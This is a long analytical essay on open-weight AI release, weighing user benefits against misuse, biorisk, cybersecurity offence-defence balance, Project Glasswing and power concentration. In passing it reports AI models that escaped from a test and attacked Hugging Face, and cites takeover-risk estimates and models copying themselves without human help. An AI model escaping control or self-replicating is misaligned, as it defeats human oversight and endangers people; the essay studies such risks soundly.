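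In his case that inference is sound. A phone cost around 5,000 rupees, so fishers had good reason to ask whether it was worth the money. They could see the result every morning in the price they got, so anyone who gained nothing would soon have known. Jensen estimates that the phone paid for itself in less than two months.

Facebook, by contrast, was free, and a student who felt worse a year after joining had no easy way to tell whether it was the cause. Braghieri and colleagues discuss three experiments that paid people to cut down on social media. All three found that using it lowered people's reported well-being, and one found evidence of addiction. The experiments have weaknesses, since participants knew what they were being paid for and the money itself may have cheered them up. But together with the college study, they make it hard to treat heavy use as proof of benefit.

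People may also choose a tool because everyone else has it. To take invented numbers, suppose a student's well-being would be 10 if nobody at her college used a social network, 8 if everybody did, and 5 if everybody but her did. Once the others have joined, she gains by joining too, since that moves her from 5 to 8. But she was at 10 before the network arrived, so her choice to join doesn't show that its arrival made her better off. A job applicant who uses a chatbot because the other applicants do may be in the same position.

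Chatbots fall somewhere between phones and Facebook. A programmer who asks for a piece of code can run it and see whether it works. A pupil who copies an answer gets a good mark but won't find out what she failed to learn until the exam, if at all. A shopkeeper could easily miss a loss of 8%, because small businesses often have good and bad months for other reasons. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* cites a survey in which 47% of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. This is strong evidence that founders expect AI to help their businesses, but much weaker evidence that it does.

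So an adult's choice deserves most weight when she pays for the tool herself and can quickly see whether it works. When the effects are slow or hard to notice, a trial is better evidence than her choice, but that is no reason to forbid her from using the tool at her own risk. The reply doesn't cover a ministry that buys chatbots for every school, because the pupils and teachers did not choose them. Peru tested its laptops in randomized trials, but it kept distributing them on a huge scale and had bought most of them before the first results came.

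## How the risk grows as more people have access

The laptops in Peru did little for pupils' test scores, but they endangered nobody else. Other technologies do more damage as they spread, in three ways. A product can harm its users, ordinary use can wear out something everybody relies on, or one person can cause a catastrophe with a technology that almost everyone else uses harmlessly. A million more users have a different effect in each case, so counting users is not enough to apply the risk condition.

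### Harm to users and shared harm

When a product harms its users, the total harm rises in proportion to their number. Facebook's arrival at American colleges had an effect equivalent to about two more cases of depression per hundred students. If the effect were the same everywhere, it would add 200 cases among 10,000 students and 20,000 among a million. The benefits grow at the same rate, so a product that does more good than harm for a thousand typical users also does so for a million. A company that looks for such harm can find it among early users and change the product before others start using it.

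Each course of antibiotics can help resistant bacteria survive and multiply, so a drug that cures one patient becomes slightly less useful to the next. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths, including those 1.14 million. (The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) wrongly treats the two figures as separate deaths.) The study projects that resistance will cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050. One in six laboratory-confirmed infections was resistant in 2023, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025).

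Yet the same study forecasts that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Some people take antibiotics unnecessarily, while others who need them can't get them. So rules about when doctors and farmers may use the drugs make more sense than a limit on how many people can have them.

When users share the harm a technology causes, growth in their number alone can turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user gains $100 but costs every other user a hundredth of a cent. With 100,000 users, each loses about $10 to the others and keeps $90. The total gain is largest at 500,000 users, who keep $50 each, or $25 million altogether. But the next person still gains almost $50 by joining, so people keep joining until there are a million users and nobody gains anything. Job applications written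 by chatbots could lose their benefit in the same way if recruiters stop reading covering letters once everyone can produce a good one.

### When one user is enough

Catastrophic misuse needs a different calculation. Suppose that each of N users has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that no user's behaviour affects any other's. The formula for the chance that at least one of several developers mistakenly releases a dangerous model also gives the chance of at least one catastrophe:

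1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in ten million, the yearly risk is about 0.01% with a thousand users and 9.5% with a million users. At 9.5% a year, the risk over ten years is 63%.

The middle column of the table shows the results of this formula. The right-hand column shows the results without the assumption that users are independent. It is based instead on a 10% chance that the model can help someone cause a catastrophe, in which case p is one in a million, and a 90% chance that it can't, in which case p is zero. The average p is still one in ten million.

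| Users | Yearly risk if users are independent | Yearly risk if the doubt is about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 63% | 10% |

At first, ten times as many users bring ten times as much risk in both columns. The right-hand column then levels off at 10%, the chance that the model is dangerous, because extra users can't make a harmless model dangerous. With ten million users, both columns average one catastrophe a year, but in the right-hand column this average comes from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and causes about ten a year.

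Users can also influence each other. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) worries that an early attack with heavy media coverage could inspire others, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States. An attack could also lead governments to tighten security, which would make the next one less likely.

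The assumption that p is the same for everyone is even less realistic. Most people would never try to start an epidemic, and most of those who would try lack the skill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by individuals and very small groups. He assumes that, without help from AI, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are about 30 times as likely to attempt one in a given year as the least trained group in his model.

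He then supposes that AI becomes good enough to coach people in the laboratory and help them plan an attack, and that nobody adds further safeguards. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, partly because the newly capable are less likely to try than the specialists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) assumed that giving orders of magnitude more people the skills would also raise the risk by orders of magnitude. Righetti's model also suggests that the risk rises with the number of capable people, but more slowly.

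His figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% a year for the higher risk. But the point that users pose unequal risks doesn't depend on them. A terrorist looking for a tool may be among the first to download it, and the next million users may add very little danger.

### Whether more users change the balance

A yearly risk of 9.5% sounds like a decisive argument against access, but the number of people who benefit grows as well. Suppose that each user gains $100 a year and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. While the total risk is small, the expected net gain from N users is approximately

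N × ($100 − p × $1 trillion).

If p is one in a billion, each user adds an expected harm of $1,000 a year, ten times the $100 she gains. The net loss is $900 per user, whether access reaches a thousand people or a hundred million. If p is one in a hundred billion, the expected harm is only $10 per user, and the net gain is $90 per user at any scale. The expected harm equals the gain when p is one in ten billion.

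The number of people with access, N, only multiplies the result, so it can't turn a gain into a loss or the reverse. Someone who supports access for a million people but opposes it for a billion needs a further reason. One possible reason is a limit on total risk. If each user has a one in a hundred billion chance of causing a catastrophe each year, a billion users create a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. Another is fairness to the people who bear that risk and don't get the $100.

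If a catastrophe can happen only once, the formula overstates the harm when that catastrophe is nearly certain. At that point, another user adds $100 of benefit and almost no risk. But access still does more harm than good when p is one in a billion. Even if all eight billion or so people on Earth used the technology, their total gain would be about $800 billion, less than the cost of the near-certain catastrophe.

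The balance does change as the number of users grows if later users differ from earlier ones. Suppose the first 10 million users gain $300 each and have a p of one in a hundred billion. Their expected harm is $10 each, so giving them access is worth $2.9 billion a year. The next 20 million gain only $20 each and are ten times as dangerous, so their expected harm is $100 each and including them loses $1.6 billion a year. Giving all 30 million access is still better than giving it to nobody, by $1.3 billion a year, but stopping after the first 10 million would be worth more than twice as much.

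The Kenyan trial and the Kerala phones suggest that early users may gain more than later ones. It is less clear whether later users are more dangerous, since the most determined attackers may come early. A developer that wants to stop expanding access at the right point therefore has to know who its users are, and someone who publishes a model's weights gives up that knowledge.

The result also depends heavily on the $1 trillion figure. Greenblatt values each death in an epidemic at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, and puts the deaths from COVID at around 30 million. A repeat would then cost $30 trillion to $300 trillion. For $100 of benefit per user to justify the risk, p would have to be below one in 300 billion at the lower cost, or one in 3 trillion at the higher. Nobody can measure a probability that small by watching users, so estimates have to combine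 judgements about how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much harm they would do.

### Marginal risk

Some people could cause a catastrophe without the new model, so the p in these calculations should be only the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, comparing them with both closed models and existing technology. Suppose that a person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is three in a billion with a search engine and four in a billion with the model. The model's marginal risk is then one in a billion, and attributing all four to the model would overstate its effect fourfold.

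Kapoor and colleagues recommend six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse. An analyst should describe who might do it and how, estimate how common it already is, and find out what defences exist. The next steps are to look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions and doubts. They compared seven earlier studies with these steps and found six incomplete. They conclude that these six couldn't by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, though they don't conclude that the studies were wrong.

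They also tried the method on two kinds of misuse, and judged the marginal risk low for finding weaknesses in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for making fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people with no special skill make images of a particular person. The software judgement dates from early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's far more capable models. Still, the two cases show that the same open release can add a lot to one danger and hardly anything to another.

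Comparing open weights with a hosted model requires checking how well the host's safeguards work. If criminals can easily trick the hosted model into helping them, publishing its weights adds less risk than it would if the safeguards worked well.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also obscure a steady rise in total risk. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the yearly risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high, though each developer can truthfully say that it added only 10% to the existing risk.

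Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a complete framework for release decisions. It doesn't include a way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

To estimate marginal risk in biology, researchers need to know how much AI helps people do the practical work. Before 2025, most public studies tested only whether it helped them plan that work or find information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, do laboratory work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic,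 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Both groups worked without instruction on simplified tasks that resembled the stages of making a virus, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

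The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results point to modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and the range includes no help at all. For these models and these novices, the best guess is a small improvement, and a very large one is unlikely.

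Hong and colleagues gave the participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only eight weeks, and they began with four hours of training in how to use AI. A more patient or practised user might have got more out of the same models.

Newer models may be more helpful too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held them back. The paper also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. This reduces one obstacle, but novices with correct instructions can still fail in the lab, and another trial, preferably a larger one, would be needed to measure how often.

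In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. Thirty were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%, about five times the actual rate. The virologists overestimated most, with a median of 40%.

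The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was sensible because the trial could rule out so little. If a repeat found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, they would put the chance at 0.7%. So they think a fivefold increase in skill would come with roughly twice the risk, perhaps because most people who acquire the skill would never misuse it.

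Experts expect a larger increase if models improve a lot. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The virologists' poor predictions of the trial are a reason to treat these figures as informed opinions, not measurements.

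### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt considers models that would help far more than those in the trial appear to have done. In 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its model Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt estimates that if somebody published the weights of a model that really had this ability, about 100,000 more people a year would die in expectation than if nobody published such a model and hosted models had good safeguards.

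Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID. Greenblatt puts the increase in that chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives an expected toll of only 30,000 a year, so the other 70,000 must come from a higher probability, worse pandemics or both. If every pandemic killed 30 million people, the added probability would have to be about 0.33% a year. Greenblatt says the possible death tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the expected harm. For example, if the added probability were 0.15% and one pandemic in ten killed 400 million people while the others killed 30 million, the expected toll would be about 100,000 a year, with 60% of it from the 400-million case. He doesn't give a breakdown, so it's hard to tell which assumption matters most.

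Righetti's lower estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year is closer to the other estimate than it appears. He has annual deaths rising from 2,000 to 14,000, and each figure is the middle of a wide range. The range for the higher figure runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. Expected deaths depend on the average, which the worst possibilities pull well above the middle. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, the average increase is roughly 50,000. His scenario also differs, because he counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups and considers AI without further safeguards in general, not open weights in particular.

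If each death is valued at $1 million to $10 million, Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year amounts to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, releasing the model's weights would have to raise world output by around 0.1% to 1% more than only hosting the same model would. He doubts it would, so he would count the release as harmful if nothing else were at stake.

He still thinks the benefits may outweigh the harm, because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control and taking power. Researchers outside the big companies could use the weights of a powerful model to study how to prevent this, and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and in other ways. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 16,000 times his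 estimate of the deaths from a year of open release. If that year of release reduced those 1.6 billion expected deaths by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

This argument works just as well in reverse. If open weights increased the larger danger by one part in 16,000, they would double the expected deaths from the release. Greenblatt admits that open weights could also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. His conclusion depends mainly on whether open weights make a takeover less likely overall, and he says he doesn't fully justify his view that they do. It also depends on his high estimate of the danger. If someone expected AI to kill 0.01% of humanity on average, or about 800,000 people, the release would have to reduce that danger by an eighth to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

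Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases. He describes them as imposing "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks a company that made this decision alone would be acting aggressively. He also limits his argument to less capable models, and expects open weights to do more harm than good once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy themselves and survive without human help.

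The expected death toll also depends on precautions. Greenblatt wants developers to leave dangerous virology data out of a model's training. He thinks this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, although a determined user could train the model on that data later. Companies that make synthetic DNA could check their orders and customers much more strictly. He thinks these checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that could help design new weapons.

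## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths from publishing a dangerous model depends partly on how well people can protect themselves. A model that helps attackers may also help the people they attack. If wide access helped defenders more than attackers, publishing a powerful model could make everyone safer, even though criminals would use it too.

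### What the signatories and Amodei disagree about

In the open letter that Microsoft published, the signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that open models let many teams find and fix flaws, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They think open-source software has already shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

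In his statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei finds it "at least as likely" that broad access will help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute COVID vaccines.

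Amodei attributes a stronger claim to the signatories than they made. They say defenders need comparable models, but they don't say broad access *necessarily* helps defenders more. A developer can give a model to defenders without giving it to everyone, so this need supports open weights only if attackers already have equally good models, or if developers are bad at choosing which defenders get access. The two sides also have different dangers in mind, so the signatories could be right about computer security and Amodei about disease.

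### What decides the balance

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that it depends on who is fighting, by what means and for what purpose. AI as a whole therefore has no single balance.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs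 it.

When deciding whether to publish, researchers often say that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would ignore that and ask what the whole field should do.

Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw without help, because new attackers keep appearing. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand. The case for disclosure is even weaker for nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps people build a bomb but not a better shelter.

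Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. But they wrote before AI models became good at finding software flaws. The case that wide access helps defenders is stronger for that ability than for the fake voices and texts they discussed.

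The comparison with open-source software works less well for the models themselves, because a safer version doesn't replace the copies that attackers already have.

### What happens when both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model to show how the balance can change. Suppose a program contains N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find D. The two sides search separately and at random, and defenders fix everything they find. On average, attackers are left with

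A × (N − D)/N

flaws that they can use. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers are left with 9. If each side finds 50, they are left with 25. If each side finds 90, they are back to 9. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and later help defenders, who eventually find nearly all of them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. The assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find is more doubtful. If they fix only a fraction f, attackers are left with A × (1 − f × D/N) flaws.

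| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for attackers if defenders fix all they find | Left for attackers if defenders fix a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

If defenders fix only a quarter of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as both sides find more. The number of flaws attackers can use starts to fall only after each side has found N/(2f) flaws, where N is the number of flaws in the program and f is the share of found flaws that defenders fix. If f is a half or less, neither side can pass that point, because it would have to find more flaws than the program contains. So better AI on both sides eventually favours defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find.

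In some kinds of conflict, attackers may keep gaining however good the defence is. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is 4 out of 100 but 40 out of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path a missile could take.

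The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to later work. But in its model, the balance shifts towards defenders once they can cover every route of attack. Vaccines can't do that, because nobody can prepare one for every virus that someone might design. Masks and filtered air come closer because they work against many airborne viruses, as long as people have them before an outbreak.

### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

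The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case in which a defender needed open weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack.

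The security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. The safeguards on hosted models blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

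Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face also used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to detect the attack, but the company's account credits the model only with the analysis. According to Formosa Deportiva, Jernite told reporters that the model helped contain the attack "very quickly". That is plausible, since containing the attack required knowing which credentials the intruder had touched.

The signatories can fairly cite this case. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, so keeping GLM 5.2 off the market would have slowed the defence without preventing the attack. Hugging Face's complaint is also credible, even though its business is distributing open-weight models and it signed the letter. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is more restrained than its commercial interest would suggest.

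However, this is only one successful defence, and whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers also depends on how often criminals use the same model to attack. Hugging Face also had specialists and powerful machines, which a school or a small hospital would lack. A hosted model might have worked too if the company had already had an account with fewer safeguards for vetted defenders, although the attack data would then have left its systems. Much of the remedy also had little to do with AI. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends mostly familiar precautions, such as isolating the machines that run other people's code and using credentials that soon expire. It also advises security teams not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

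### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Three months before the attack, Anthropic had tried to help defenders without helping attackers. On 7 April it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to the general public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 partners by name (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Eight of the 11 later signed the letter in favour of open weights, counting Amazon's signature as that of Amazon Web Services.

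The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Flaws like these weaken the usual case for disclosure, because attackers might not have found them without a similar model.

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anyone who updates Firefox gets those fixes, so a few organisations with access can protect many people without it.

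Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. But by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

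It was still early then, since software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. Counting flaws of every severity, Anthropic had reported 1,596 by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to a copy of its figures on the mailing list of Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would have covered only 39% of those flaws more than five months later.

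That share is below the half that defenders must fix in the extended model before better tools favour them. The true share may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many of the unpatched flaws may be minor. But a patch protects only the people who install it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports Anthropic's warning that a maintainer's patch may not yet have reached most users.

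### Who was left out, and whether it mattered

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. The new members included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the roughly 200 organisations with access were at most about 0.1% of that number.

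Access would have made little difference to some of the others. A volunteer who can't keep up with the flaws Anthropic has already reported gains little from a tool that finds more. A company with its own programmers can benefit more. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model Anthropic sold to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. This is good evidence that broad hosted access helps defenders, at least those who can change the software they depend on.

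When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it could not get Anthropic's Fable 5 to read its logs. Fable 5, released in June, was a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). The refusal came from the same attempt to separate defenders from attackers, under which selected partners could use Mythos Preview to look for ways into their own systems. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals, which should reduce such refusals if Anthropic approves people before they need help.

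The Mythos release is strong evidence that defenders can benefit from a dangerous tool before the public has it. But nobody can tell from the release how many attacks the restriction prevented, because that depends on what criminals would have done with the model. Almost all the figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its approach works, and they are counts of flaws rather than attacks.

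### Different answers for software, fraud and disease

In software, defenders will probably have the advantage in the long run. The people who write a program can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one patch can protect every user. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if programmers could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than they added new ones. The danger is greatest just after a new model makes flaws much easier to find, when old software is still full of them.

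That is a good reason to give such a model first to the people who maintain widely used software, then to other defenders, and only later to everyone. The delay should depend on how many users have installed the fixes. Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks. If that lag held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, when most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but wants governments to put more effort into patching and resilience. Anthropic's spending could also have done more for patching. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but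 a volunteer still has to review each patch.

Once attackers have a comparable model, there is no longer a good reason to withhold it from defenders. Broad hosted access might still be enough for most defenders. Open weights are most valuable to those who can't send their data to another company or whose host refuses legitimate requests, as Hugging Face found.

Fraud is harder to fix because the weakness is often a person's trust in a voice or a message. Banks can still protect many customers at once. At one bank in Anthropic's programme, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. But detecting fake voices on ordinary calls might require monitoring everyone's conversations, and would sometimes flag innocent calls. Giving everybody a better voice generator adds little to either defence,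 so wide access probably helps attackers more when the threat is impersonation.

Amodei has the better argument about contagious disease, although he exaggerates the delay in developing vaccines. Regulators authorised the first COVID vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Making enough doses and getting them to people took longer, and there is still no HIV vaccine. A model may speed up vaccine design, but it does much less to speed up clinical trials, build factories or persuade people to be vaccinated.

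Software and biology also differ in how many defenders need the tool themselves. Hundreds of thousands of organisations have software to protect, but far fewer laboratories design vaccines or track new viruses, and a developer could vet those laboratories and give them hosted access. Publishing the weights of a model that could substantially help someone make a pandemic virus would therefore add many possible attackers and few useful defenders. The trial with novices suggests that the models of 2025 gave only modest help with laboratory work, so this argument applies to more capable models. It would be weaker if clean air, good masks and rapid vaccine production were already in place, none of which requires open weights.

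## Whether holding access back concentrates power

Vetting laboratories before giving them a dangerous model keeps it from most attackers, but somebody has to decide which laboratories qualify, what the model will do for them and when their access ends. Many defenders of wide access consider this power a danger in itself. If AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, whoever holds back the best systems will have an advantage over everyone else, and can make access conditional on good behaviour.

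### Living by someone else's permission

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains what is wrong with this kind of dependence in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a person is free only if nobody dominates her, meaning that nobody can interfere in her choices as they please. On this view, being left alone is not enough for freedom. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because he could change his mind tomorrow and she has to keep him happy.

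Pettit doesn't object to interference that the people affected by it control. A law can limit people's choices without dominating them, for example, if they can challenge it in court and vote out the politicians who passed it. On this account, a company's refusal to let someone use its model is troubling when that person needs the model, has no good alternative, and can't demand reasons or appeal.

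On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a similar point by contrasting free yeomen with corporate serfs. A yeoman owned the land he farmed, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. He adds that people could still be yeomen without open weights, though the ways are "fewer and harder".

Pettit's idea also counts against spreading some capabilities. Someone who could start an epidemic at home would have unchecked power over his neighbours, who couldn't vote him out.

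### Who presses the argument

The open letter that Microsoft published warns that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". The first worry is about reliability, since a hospital is in trouble if its only model stops working, even by accident. The second is about what a provider could do on purpose, such as doubling its price or forbidding a line of research.

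Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, focuses on the second worry. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the view that people can be kept safe from AI only through "an extreme concentration of power". He thinks people who hoped an absolute power would look after them have usually been disappointed. His alternative, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, is for individuals with powerful AI to check one another and help balance the power of businesses and governments.

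According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, Zuckerberg thinks broad access can deal with many cybersecurity problems, but he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment where the risks are biological.

Meta would also gain from the policy Zuckerberg recommends. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that the company may be returning to open weights to regain momentum, after a year of mixed open and closed releases in which its models fell short of its rivals'. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* quotes his prediction that the balance of power will favour individuals if Meta's "beliefs and principles lead". That would not meet Pettit's standard, because people would still depend on Meta to keep its principles.

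Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as only a question of who holds power, when it is also a question of whether anyone can control the systems. This is a good objection, because people would not gain power if everybody had a system that didn't do what its users wanted.

News Anyway quotes Sam Altman as saying on a podcast that the current fight is over "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that every time humanity has traded liberty for safety, it has been "a long-term net loss". His historical claim is plainly too strong, since most countries require surgeons to qualify and drivers to pass a test, and few people regret it. It also fits badly with his April principles, in which he foresaw periods when OpenAI would give up some empowerment for resilience. He could more easily defend the narrower claim that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. OpenAI also keeps its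 leading models closed, so its customers use them on its terms.

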